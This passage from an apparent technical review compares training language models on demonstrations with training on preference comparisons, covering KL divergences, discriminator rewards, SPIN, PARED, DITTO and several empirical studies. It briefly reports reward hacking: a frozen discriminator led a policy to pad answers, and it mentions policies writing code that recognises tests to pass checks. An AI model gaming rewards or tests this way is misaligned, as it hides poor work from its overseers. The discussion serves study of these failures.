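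A very good expert also reveals little about the answers she avoids. With rewards of 1, 2 and 4 for A, B and C and equal habits, an agent with $\beta = 0.25$ would write C in all but about one of every 3,000 replies. Her replies show that C is best but provide almost no evidence on whether B is better than A. This won't matter while C is available. But if a customer has opened the box and can't have store credit, the developers need to know whether A or B is better, and they could find out by asking someone to compare them.

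Self-play pairs, in which a demonstration always beats the policy's own answer, don't escape the problem. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry formula fits exactly when the winners and losers for each prompt come independently from two separate sources, and these pairs fit that description. The score it recovers is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the expert and the policy write the answer. If the agent writes C in 84% of replies and the policy writes it in 0.1%, its score is 6.7. But the agent's favourite closing phrase would also score highly if the policy rarely used it. The formula is then correct as a description of the data, but the score measures how typical an answer is of the expert, not how good it is.

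Sun argues that developers want good answers and needn't recover the exact reward. This is a fair reply when the policy only has to imitate the expert in familiar situations, but it is weaker when optimisation goes beyond that, because rewards that agree on the recorded answers can disagree about new ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a judge's choice doesn't show how much she valued caution or brevity, or how she would compare two longer answers.

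| Data | Assumption | What can happen when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Each answer has one score that all judges share | The majority's taste replaces everyone else's, and real disagreement looks like noise |
| Comparisons | Preferences don't run in a circle | No scores fit, and the result depends on which pairs developers collected |
| Comparisons | A score gap means the same for every prompt | Optimisation pushes too hard on some prompts and too little on others |
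| Comparisons | Judges favour good answers | The policy learns to please judges through length or agreement |
| Demonstrations | The expert is close to optimal and considered every option | The model copies mistakes, or a learned reward treats habits and ignorance as values |
| Demonstrations | The examples cover the situations the model will meet | The model applies a familiar pattern where it doesn't belong |
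| Demonstrations | The model can know what the expert knows | The model loses accuracy on other facts and invents answers |
| Demonstrations | The model learns only what the text visibly contains | The model picks up hidden traits from the model that wrote the text |

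## Learning more from demonstrations than imitation

SFT trains a model to copy demonstrations. Developers can instead compare each demonstration with the policy's own reply to the same prompt and turn the difference into a reward, which can then score replies that no expert wrote. How much this improves on SFT depends on why SFT falls short of the expert. Researchers have offered two explanations: SFT uses an unsuitable measure of distance from the expert, and its errors accumulate over a long answer.

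### Forward and reverse KL divergence

SFT minimises the forward KL divergence from the expert's distribution of answers, $p_E$, to the policy's, $\pi$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_E\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y p_E(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_E(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

Each answer counts in proportion to how often the expert writes it. The reverse KL divergence swaps the two distributions, so each answer counts in proportion to how often the policy writes it:

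$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_E) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p_E(y \mid x)}.$$

The two lead to different policies when the policy can't match the expert exactly.

Suppose the agents at another shop answer the customer with the headphones by offering store credit (reply C) 60% of the time, by offering to ask a manager (B) 39% of the time, and with the curt refusal (A) 1% of the time. The model is too small to copy these shares, and training can reach only one of two policies:

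| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1% | 39% | 60% | – | – |
| Broad policy | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow policy | 1% | 1% | 98% | 1.13 | 0.44 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad policy. The narrow policy almost never writes B, which alone adds $0.39 \times \ln 39 \approx 1.43$ to its forward KL. The broad policy refuses curtly thirty times as often as the agents do, but this adds little to its forward KL because A has a weight of only 1%. In reverse KL the same refusals add $0.30 \times \ln 30 \approx 1.02$, so reverse KL is lower for the narrow policy.

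Researchers call the first behaviour mass-covering and the second mode-seeking. The narrow policy is better for the customer here because it nearly always offers her store credit. For a birthday poem, a policy that always wrote the same poem would be worse than one that covered the expert's whole range. Sun and van der Schaar use the distinction to explain why SFT fell short of its demonstrator on open-ended requests for help but not on harmful requests, which have few acceptable answers.

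Reverse KL is harder to minimise because it requires the probability that the expert would have written each of the policy's answers, and a file of the agents' replies doesn't contain those probabilities. SFT needs only the policy's probability for each of the expert's answers, which the model computes directly.

### Do errors grow with length?

The second explanation is that a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of an answer's length, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed. Zeng, Liu and colleagues cite such results as a reason SFT may not be the most effective way to learn from demonstrations. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this growth is not inevitable.

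The older bound takes the error rate per token as given. But that rate depends on training, and a longer demonstration also gives the model more tokens to learn from. Foster and colleagues analyse behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss SFT uses. For an expert who always gives the same answer to the same prompt, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(p_E) - J(\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

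where $J$ is the expected total reward, $n$ the number of demonstrations, $R$ the largest total reward an answer can earn, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that training can choose from. The length of the answer doesn't appear.

Suppose a judge gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, so that $R = 1$, and suppose the logarithm is 100. With 10,000 demonstrations, the policy scores at most 0.08 points below the expert, whether replies are 20 or 2,000 tokens long. The older bound is proportional to reply length. Leaving out constants, it allows a loss of 2 points on a 200-token reply, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

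The proof uses the fact that the policy's text and the expert's text are identical up to the first token on which they differ. So the chance that they differ somewhere is the same whether the policy writes the reply itself or predicts the expert's, which is what SFT trains it to do. After its first mistake the policy may go badly wrong, but it can lose at most $R$.

If each token earns its own reward, $R$ grows with length, and the bound grows linearly with length rather than quadratically. Foster and colleagues also prove that no learner can do better in general, even one that can ask the expert for the right action in every state it reaches.

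These results require one network to choose the token at every position, which is true of language models. They also require the model to be able to represent the expert. When it can't, the harm from the mismatch can again grow as answers get longer. Most experiments with demonstrations fall far short of this second condition, because a model with a few billion parameters imitates a far larger one.

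Experts also give different answers to the same prompt. The loss then shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations. When experts vary this way and each token has its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the answer's length.

In experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, longer episodes did not make the imitator noticeably worse. But in the task closest to language, where a small network learned to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, errors rose as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert network, which had to become more complex to handle longer sequences and so became harder to imitate.

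Practice can help for reasons unrelated to length. Foster and colleagues construct a task, which they acknowledge is artificial, where the expert's first move is very complicated but any first move is easy to follow up correctly. A learner that only has recordings must master the first move, while one that can ask the expert what to do next needs to learn only the follow-up. Similarly, the shop's agents may open their replies in hundreds of ways, but a policy doesn't need to reproduce them all if it knows how to get from its own opening to the offer of store credit.

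Compounding errors are therefore a weak argument against SFT when the model can copy the expert. They are a better argument when a small model imitates a much stronger one, although the methods that follow don't let the learner query an expert either.

### A reward from a classifier

To minimise reverse KL without knowing $p_E$, developers can train a discriminator. It receives an answer and outputs $D$, the probability that the expert wrote it and not the policy. Training shows it equal numbers of both kinds. For any one answer, the discriminator does best at the $D$ that maximises

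$$p_E \log D + \pi \log(1 - D).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_E/D = \pi/(1-D)$, and hence

$$D = \frac{p_E}{p_E + \pi}, \qquad r = \log D - \log(1-D) = \log\frac{p_E}{\pi}.$$

The unknown probability now appears only inside a ratio that the classifier has estimated. The average of $-r$ over the policy's own answers equals the reverse KL divergence, so maximising the reward $r$ minimises the divergence. Bradley–Terry training on self-play pairs recovers the same ratio.

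The reward changes as the policy does. Suppose the policy starts by writing A, B and C equally often, and that optimisation then moves it to 1%, 9% and 90%:

| Reply | Agents | Policy at the start | Reward | Policy later | Reward after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 33.3% | −3.5 | 1% | 0 |
| B | 39% | 33.3% | 0.16 | 9% | 1.5 |
| C | 60% | 33.3% | 0.59 | 90% | −0.41 |

At the start C has the highest reward, and a policy that kept optimising those first scores without a penalty would end up writing nothing else. Refitting the discriminator corrects this. Because the policy now writes C more often than the agents do, C's reward turns negative, while B's rises. Developers therefore alternate between fitting the discriminator to the policy's latest answers and training the policy on the new reward. When the policy writes each reply as often as the agents do, $D$ is one half for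 every reply and every reward is zero.

With unlimited data and a large enough model, this procedure and SFT would arrive at the same policy, because both divergences reach zero only when the policy matches the expert. Any advantage must come from a limit on the model, as in the first table, or on the data. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, give a small example of limited data. A prompt has three possible answers, the reference policy writes them equally often, and every demonstration contains the third. SFT, run to its optimum, gives that answer a probability of 100%. Inverse reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and a reward limited to between 0 and $R$ gives it

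$$\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2 + e^{R/\beta}}.$$

With $R = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the demonstrated answer has a probability of 79%, and the two unseen answers have about 11% each. The model keeps some of what it learned in pre-training. Stopping SFT early gives part of this benefit with less work, but a reward model could also tell the two unseen answers apart if one resembles the demonstrations more.

Li, Li and colleagues checked this on Anthropic's preference data, using only the preferred answers as demonstrations. On test pairs, the SFT model gave a higher probability to the rejected answers than to the preferred ones. Both of their inverse methods favoured the preferred answers, although none of the three models was trained on rejected answers.

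### Judging who wrote an answer instead of how good it is

A discriminator trained to tell the agents' replies from the policy's may learn to reward the agents' incidental habits. For example, if every agent signs off with a first name and the policy never does, the discriminator could score a curt refusal signed "Dana" above an unsigned offer of store credit.

To fix this, Sun and van der Schaar first run SFT on the demonstrations, then train the discriminator to tell the SFT model's answers (the positive examples) from the initial model's (the negative ones), leaving the demonstrations themselves out of the comparison. Both sets of answers come from the same network, before and after fine-tuning, so they differ little in the habits that would let the discriminator recognize an outside author.

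They also considered contrasting the demonstrations with the SFT model's answers, and expected this to work even worse. After SFT the two are closer in quality, so more of the remaining difference between them comes from who wrote them.

They also don't alternate between training the discriminator and the model, because adversarial training is unstable and takes a lot of compute, especially for large models. Instead, they train the discriminator once, then use its score to pick the best of N answers from the SFT model. At its optimum, the score equals $\log(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the initial model. It is therefore high for answers that SFT made more likely, so selecting by it extrapolates the change that SFT made.

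Suppose SFT raised the share of replies that offer store credit from 0.1% to 10%. Those replies would then score 4.7 points above the rest, and optimising the SFT model against this reward with $\beta = 1$ would raise their share to more than 90%. This is useful if SFT has moved the model in the right direction but not far enough. It does not correct unwanted habits that the model learned from SFT. If the SFT model has learned to sign off as Dana, the signature still separates its answers from the initial model's, so answers that include it will get a higher reward.

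### Rewards for single tokens

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, use a similar ratio without training a discriminator. They prove that SFT is equivalent to a special case of an existing inverse method, so a model trained with SFT already contains a reward for each token. They calculate it as

$$\hat r = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}} - \log \pi_{\text{half}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{half}}$ is a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT. A token scores highly if the second half of training made it more probable.

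The subtraction matters because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. If the reward were $\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}$ alone, every extra token would lower the total, and the policy would learn to stop early. Removing the half-trained copy often lowered the win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points.

In one of their examples, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for five hours of overtime. When they changed the 1.2 in a solution to 2.2, the reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little elsewhere, whereas a single score for the whole answer would show only that something was wrong.

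Li, Vu and colleagues trained four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations written by language models, then continued training them with reinforcement learning on the same prompts, using the token rewards. On the AlpacaEval prompts, GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers to the SFT model's in 57% to 67% of comparisons. When they gave the same total reward only at the end of each answer, the results varied more. On Mistral 7B, this version won 46.6% of comparisons with the SFT model, while the version trained with token rewards won 61.0%.

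The gains are evidence that SFT does not use all the information in the demonstrations, since the second stage had no new prompts or answers. But the reward is only as good as the direction in which SFT was moving the model, a limitation that also applies to Sun and van der Schaar's discriminator.

### Self-play and alternating training

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN as a game between two versions of the same model. It begins with an SFT model. In each round, a copy of the current policy $\pi_t$ learns to prefer the demonstration $y^*$ to an answer $y'$ that $\pi_t$ wrote, and then becomes the policy for the next round. The loss is

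$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi(y^* \mid x)}{\pi_t(y^* \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right),$$

which is the DPO loss with the previous version as the reference and the demonstration as the permanent winner. Unlike the alternating procedure above, SPIN has no separate discriminator. The ratio between the new and old versions of the policy plays that part.

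Chen and colleagues prove that, if the model can represent the result, a round that reaches the optimum gives

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t \left(\frac{p_E}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the policy matches the expert after one round. With $\lambda = 2$, a policy that starts by writing A, B and C equally often writes them 7%, 42% and 52% of the time after one round and 3%, 41% and 56% after two, approaching the agents' 1%, 39% and 60%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the same policy overshoots and writes C 99% of the time after one round. Chen and colleagues note that a larger $\lambda$ makes training more stable as the policy nears the expert.

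The process stops when the policy matches the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations therefore limits how well the policy can perform.

SPIN started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through SFT on 200,000 UltraChat conversations written by OpenAI models, and it used 50,000 of the same prompts. Over four rounds, the model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks, rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with smaller gains each round. Two more passes of ordinary SFT over the data improved the average by less than one point.

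In one example from the SPIN paper, the SFT model was asked how people in Southampton commute and invented exact percentages for cars, buses and bicycles. The demonstration included a disclaimer about lacking current data and named buses as the traditional choice. After one round of SPIN, the model described the options without percentages. SFT had already trained the model on demonstrations like this one, but its loss did not use the invented answer. SPIN paired that answer with the demonstration and trained the model to prefer the demonstration.

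Zeng, Liu and colleagues alternated between training a separate reward model and training the policy, as AIHF does, but learned the reward from demonstrations alone. They compared this with SPIN on another 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraChat. On MT-Bench, where a model judge scores answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, the results were:

| Method | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
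|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 5.37 | 6.16 | 3.29 |
| Alternating inverse reinforcement learning | 5.37 | 6.33 | 6.60 |

SPIN's accuracy on school mathematics also fell, from 39.9% before training to 24.8% after the second round, while the inverse method reached 41.2%. In SPIN, the losing answers come from the previous version of the policy and stay fixed until the round ends. The inverse method uses a separate reward model, which can score new answers as the policy generates them. Zeng, Liu and colleagues think that fixed pairs become less like the policy's output as the policy changes, which can make training unstable.

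Other results suggest that the collapse isn't a general property of SPIN. Chen and colleagues report that the MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 with SPIN, and Li, Vu and colleagues found SPIN slightly better than SFT on all four of their models. The starting checkpoints and settings differed across these experiments. An overshoot like the one with $\lambda = 0.1$ may have caused the collapse. SPIN is probably more sensitive to its settings than the inverse method, but a single comparison can't show by how much.

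The separate reward model was also more accurate at picking the better answer in RewardBench's answer pairs. The inverse method's reward model was right 68.5% of the time after one round and 69.8% after two, while the reward implied by SPIN's policy was right 43.8% and then 38.9% of the time, worse than guessing. On safety, however, the reward model's accuracy fell from 62.2% before training to 48.9%. Demonstrations of helpful conversation seem to have taught it little about when an assistant should refuse.

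In a second test, Zeng, Liu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise using 10,000 summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o preferred the small model's summaries to the larger model's 24% of the time after SFT and 33% of the time after the inverse method, which used no additional demonstrations.

### PARED and its eight features

Wiliński and colleagues restrict the discriminator's input to guard against it learning to identify who wrote an answer. Their method, Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations (PARED), reduces every answer to eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another model, Gemma 3 27B, five describe the mix of topics, and the last is the answer's length. A signature at the end of an answer would have almost no effect on any of these numbers.

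The discriminator is a logistic classifier that uses the eight numbers, their squares and the products of each pair, 44 terms in all. Developers can read its weights to see which properties it rewards. The reward is $\log D$ instead of the earlier $\log D - \log(1-D)$. The two are almost the same for answers that look unlike the expert's, but they diverge for answers that look very much like the expert's. Raising $D$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 points to the earlier reward and only 0.009 to $\log D$, so the policy gains little by becoming extremely typical of the expert.

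For the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, in answer to prompts from Anthropic's preference dataset. Each audience had its own discriminator. One policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, served both and was told which audience it was addressing. During reinforcement learning, with the usual KL penalty, Wiliński and colleagues repeatedly refitted the discriminators to the policy's recent answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience. The win rates leave out ties:

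| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED, without SFT | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, SFT did better than PARED, and combining them did better than either alone. With 500, PARED did better than SFT, and adding SFT to PARED barely helped. For adults, SFT on 500 examples left the model slightly worse than before, winning 46.9% of comparisons, while PARED alone won 68.2%. These results fit the argument that a reward helps most when data are limited.

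The improvement after SFT might have come only from optimising the two quality scores, not from the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues tested this by training on the average of the two scores. Starting from the original model, this did as well as PARED, at 72.4%. Starting from the SFT model, it reduced the win rate to 73.8%. The demonstrations therefore seem to have helped in this case by showing how much of each property a good answer has. But when they repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B, PARED after SFT won 61.8% of comparisons and training directly on the scores won 75.9%.

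A simpler method than PARED builds preference pairs from the demonstrations, with the policy's own answer always the loser, and runs DPO on them after SFT. This method won 82.0% of comparisons. Its 95% confidence interval (78.9% to 84.7%) overlaps with PARED's (83.0% to 88.2%), so PARED's advantage is uncertain.

The most useful result comes from Wiliński and colleagues, who fitted a discriminator once, froze it, and trained the SFT model on its reward. The average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The discriminator's weights on length were positive for both audiences, so the policy could raise its score by writing more. By the end, the discriminator ranked the policy's answer above the expert's in about 92% of pairs, although it had learned to rank the expert's higher.

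With regular refitting, answers stayed at about 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%, compared with 58.1% for the frozen reward. When the researchers removed length from the features, refitting made little difference, with win rates of 84.6% and 83.7%. Refitting helped here mainly by closing one loophole, which the researchers could find because the features have names. They note that using a small set of features does not prevent reward hacking in general.

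Telling an expert's answers from the policy's is also easier than ranking the policy's own answers. PARED's discriminators placed an expert's answer above a model's in 83% of pairs for adults and 91% for children. When the same scores were used to pick the best of 16 answers, the chosen answer beat a random alternative only 58.2% of the time. This is partly because the candidates were similar, but the gap also suggests that a discriminator can recognize expert writing well without being good at judging the quality of answers.

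It is unclear why PARED works so well after SFT. Training from the original Qwen model moved the answers closer to the demonstrations on the eight features, but training from the SFT model moved them further away, even though the win rate rose. The improvement may therefore partly depend on the choice of judge. Wiliński and colleagues used only one, and warn that it may favour certain styles or lengths. Their confidence intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

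### Critics, verifiers and frozen features

Wiliński and colleagues describe three other recent methods that use demonstrations as more than text to copy. RARO, which Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov introduced in *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), trains a critic alongside the policy on pairs of expert and policy answers. It is meant for reasoning tasks where no program can check the result.

VARL, from *Right in the Right Way* (Damani and colleagues, 2026), is for tasks where a program can check the result. A policy rewarded only for passing the check may learn to pass it in unintended ways, such as writing code that recognises the tests. VARL adds a discriminator trained on demonstrations and the policy's current answers, so an answer must both pass the check and resemble an expert's. This relies less on the demonstrations than training on a discriminator's reward alone, because they don't have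 to define success.

Energy-based fine-tuning, from *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi and colleagues, 2026), passes demonstrations and the policy's answers through a frozen language model, records the internal activations, and rewards the policy for bringing its average activations closer to those of the demonstrations. In practice it also keeps the ordinary SFT loss. Training is simpler than in PARED because there is no discriminator to refit, but the features are thousands of unnamed activations, so a developer who saw answers growing longer could not look up the weight responsible.

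## Experiments that compare the two directly

A direct comparison needs two models that start out the same, one trained on demonstrations and the other on human preferences. InstructGPT and Llama 2's chat models don't provide this because their RLHF started from a model already trained on demonstrations, and PARED's tests included no human comparisons. A few studies come closer: some compare the two kinds of data, some measure what preference data adds after demonstrations, and one divides a fixed budget between them.

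### Demonstrations instead of comparisons

Sun and van der Schaar trained small models on the two halves of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. For the half about harmful requests, GPT-2 learned from either 25,600 answers by GPT-4 or 42,500 preference pairs. For the half about helpfulness, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma learned from either 42,700 answers or 43,800 pairs. They then scored the results with public reward models. On both tasks, DPO worked better when it used GPT-4's answers as the winners and the starting model's answers as the losers than when it used the preference pairs.

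A second experiment compared two reward models by using each to pick the best of many answers from the same SFT model, which was trained on GPT-4's demonstrations. One reward model was the discriminator that distinguishes the SFT model's answers from the starting model's. The other was trained in the usual way on the HH-RLHF pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and an answer won only if GPT-4 chose it both times.

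| Task | Match-up | First wins | Tie | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Demonstration reward vs preference reward | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Harmlessness | Demonstration reward vs SFT alone | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmlessness | Preference reward vs SFT alone | 48.6% | 26.0% | 25.4% |
| Helpfulness | Demonstration reward vs preference reward | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |
| Helpfulness | Demonstration reward vs SFT alone | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
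| Helpfulness | Preference reward vs SFT alone | 94.3% | 3.6% | 2.1% |

The demonstration-based reward was clearly better on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness. Using either reward model affected helpfulness far more than which data it was trained on.

GPT-4 may have been biased towards answers that resembled its own, but a public reward model also scored the demonstration-based choices higher on harmlessness. When the demonstration-based and preference-based reward models each picked the best of 50 answers, the public model's average score was 2.33 for the demonstration-based picks and 2.06 for the preference-based picks.

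The test was still uneven because the demonstration-based reward model was trained on answers from the same model whose answers it then ranked, while the preference-based one was trained on other models' answers. Training the preference-based model on new comparisons between the SFT model's own answers would have been fairer. Both reward models also chose among answers that depended on GPT-4's demonstrations, so the experiment compares two sources of reward, not two complete ways of aligning a model.

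In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) studied the narrower question of how many comparisons it takes to match a few demonstrations when the aim is to write like one particular person. Their method, Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization (DITTO), starts with brief SFT on a handful of the person's texts, then runs rounds of DPO on self-play pairs, as in SPIN.

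DITTO makes more use of old answers than SPIN does. In each batch of training pairs, 70% set the person's text against the current policy's answer, 20% set it against an earlier version's answer, and 10% set a later version's answer against an earlier one's. DITTO also keeps the first SFT model as DPO's reference throughout. Updating the reference every round, as SPIN does, lowered the average win rate from 70.1% to 45.8%, probably because the policy overfitted to so few texts.

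To compare DITTO with preference data, one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations for email tasks and labelled 500 pairs of answers from Mistral 7B Instruct. DPO on the 500 pairs didn't bring the model closer to DITTO's results. Even when the model was first trained on the four demonstrations with SFT and the pairs were sampled from the resulting model, it took more than 500 choices to match DITTO. This is probably because neither of two generic emails sounds like the researcher, so a choice between them gives the model little information about the researcher's style.

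The preference data probably also took much more effort to collect. If comparing two emails takes 30 seconds, 500 choices take more than four hours, while writing four emails at ten minutes each takes 40 minutes.

This is good evidence that demonstrations suit personal style, but it comes from one person, who had helped to design the method, and each win rate is based on 20 pairs of outputs. If a method won 14 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate would be about 48% to 85%. The paper's larger tests, on 20 authors' writing and with 16 volunteers, had no preference data. In the volunteers' blind judgements, DITTO won 68.8% of comparisons with the other methods and SFT won 55.5%.

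DITTO also relied on earlier alignment. After SFT, a version of Mistral that had not learned to follow instructions won only 10.4% of comparisons with DITTO. A few demonstrations can adapt an aligned model to one person, but they don't replace the training that taught it to follow instructions.

### Comparisons after demonstrations

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on medical tasks, first with SFT and then with DPO. The tasks were:

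- deciding whether a passage describes a urinary tract infection (300 training examples)
- answering open-ended medical exam questions (4,095 examples)
- summarising hospital discharge notes (4,500 examples)
- sorting patients' messages by who should reply and by urgency (1,300 examples)

The F1 score in the table counts both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Llama: start | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Mistral: start | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
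|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection or not (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Exam questions (accuracy) | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Summaries (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Who should reply (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Urgent or not (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Mistral's SFT score on who should reply is 0.52 in the abstract and 0.58 in the results text. Either way, DPO added a good deal on that task. It also helped with exam questions and summaries, but it didn't improve on SFT in the infection task, and it helped only Llama on urgency. Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT is enough for tasks that depend on spotting words, while DPO teaches a model to recognise subtler patterns. Their experiments don't test this explanation.

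The preference pairs in this study are unusual because no one compared two answers to make them. The preferred answer was always the demonstration already used for SFT. The rejected answer was the other label in the sorting tasks, a random wrong option in the exam questions, and a summary by the weaker Llama 2 for the discharge notes. When a message can go only to a physician or a medical assistant, the label "physician" already implies that "medical assistant" is wrong, so DPO improved the results on that task without any new information about which answer was right.

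The clinical results are therefore better evidence that SFT doesn't learn everything it could from demonstrations than that human comparisons are necessary. Longer SFT probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because the researchers set the number of training steps at the point where the SFT model's error on separate examples stopped falling. Physicians graded the exam answers, and two graders agreed on 97.2% of them, which makes this one of the better-measured results in these comparisons. DPO also took two to four times as much computing time as SFT.

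Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used real human comparisons and tested how well each method generalises to unfamiliar prompts. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with SFT on about 120,000 Reddit posts and their summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 of Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons and used it to train the SFT model further with PPO. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with reference summaries, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which none of the models had been trained on.

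RLHF beat SFT on both Reddit and news summaries. Its lead didn't depend much on how familiar the material was, since all the methods did worse on news by a similar amount. The reward model transferred well to news, where it agreed with people's choices 71.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% on Reddit summaries.

They also tested models that follow general instructions, trained on demonstrations from text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that LIMA's developers had used for comparison. Here the results depended more on the kind of test. On a moderately different set of instructions, SFT and RLHF lost about the same amount of performance. On instructions with several steps that build on one another, RLHF lost much less. This fits the idea that a judge's rule can apply to cases that no demonstration covers, but the evidence comes from one set of models, and the RLHF model had again seen all the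 demonstrations that the SFT model had.

The gain came with a loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and the RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. The loss of variety across different posts was smaller. A stronger KL penalty should keep the policy closer to the SFT model, but it reduced variety further. This loss is a problem for writing stories, though it matters little for refund replies.

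The reward model alone doesn't seem to cause the loss of variety. When Kirk and colleagues used it only to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model, variety across posts stayed about as high as with SFT on two of their three measures. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished answers, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. It is therefore too simple to say that SFT preserves variety and RLHF destroys it.

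### One budget for both

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, divided a fixed number of training examples between demonstrations and preference pairs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 to 20,000 examples for each of four tasks: summarising, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples. For a 25% share of 10,000 examples, for instance, they used SFT on 2,500 demonstrations and then DPO on 7,500 preference pairs. Across all model sizes and settings, they completed more than 1,000 training runs.

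With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone was best. As the budget grew, the best mixture contained more preference data. On summaries, helpfulness and mathematics, a mixture of 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as a mixture of 20,000, three-quarters of them demonstrations. But on mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on a pretrained model, without any demonstrations, small models improved little or not at all on any task. The 8-billion-parameter model eventually improved at summarising and following instructions but made only modest progress in mathematics. The researchers call this the cold-start problem. The pretrained model often answered mathematics questions with a single word or phrase, even when told to reason step by step, and DPO discourages the model from moving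 far from that starting behaviour. Using less than 10% of the budget for demonstrations before running DPO raised mathematics scores by 15–20%.

The cold-start problem may have affected Sun and van der Schaar's first experiment too. They ran DPO on the preference pairs without first running SFT on demonstrations. The pairs that contained GPT-4's answers at least gave the model examples of good answers, so the result may exaggerate the weakness of ordinary comparisons.

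Counting examples is a fair way to compare the two methods only if a demonstration costs as much as a comparison. Using GPT-4o, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for a mathematics demonstration and $0.0011 for a preference label, a ratio of about two to one. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. When they simulated cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:5, demonstrations alone were best only with small budgets or when a demonstration cost much less than a comparison.

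The human prices are for crowd work, and a doctor's time costs far more. If writing becomes much more expensive than judging, comparisons become a better choice relative to demonstrations. But judging specialised answers also requires a specialist, so the ratio between the two prices may change less than either price does.

### How far the results can be trusted

The table puts the studies side by side. "Pairs" means preference pairs, whoever or whatever chose the winner.

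| Study | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Model trained | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and van der Schaar | 25,600 and 42,700 by GPT-4 | 42,500 and 43,800 pairs from HH-RLHF | GPT-2, Gemma 2B | Reward models, GPT-4 | Demonstrations ahead on harmlessness; reward models close on helpfulness |
| Shaikh and colleagues | 4 by one researcher | Up to 500 pairs chosen by the same person | Mistral 7B | 20 pairs of outputs | More than 500 comparisons needed to match 4 demonstrations |
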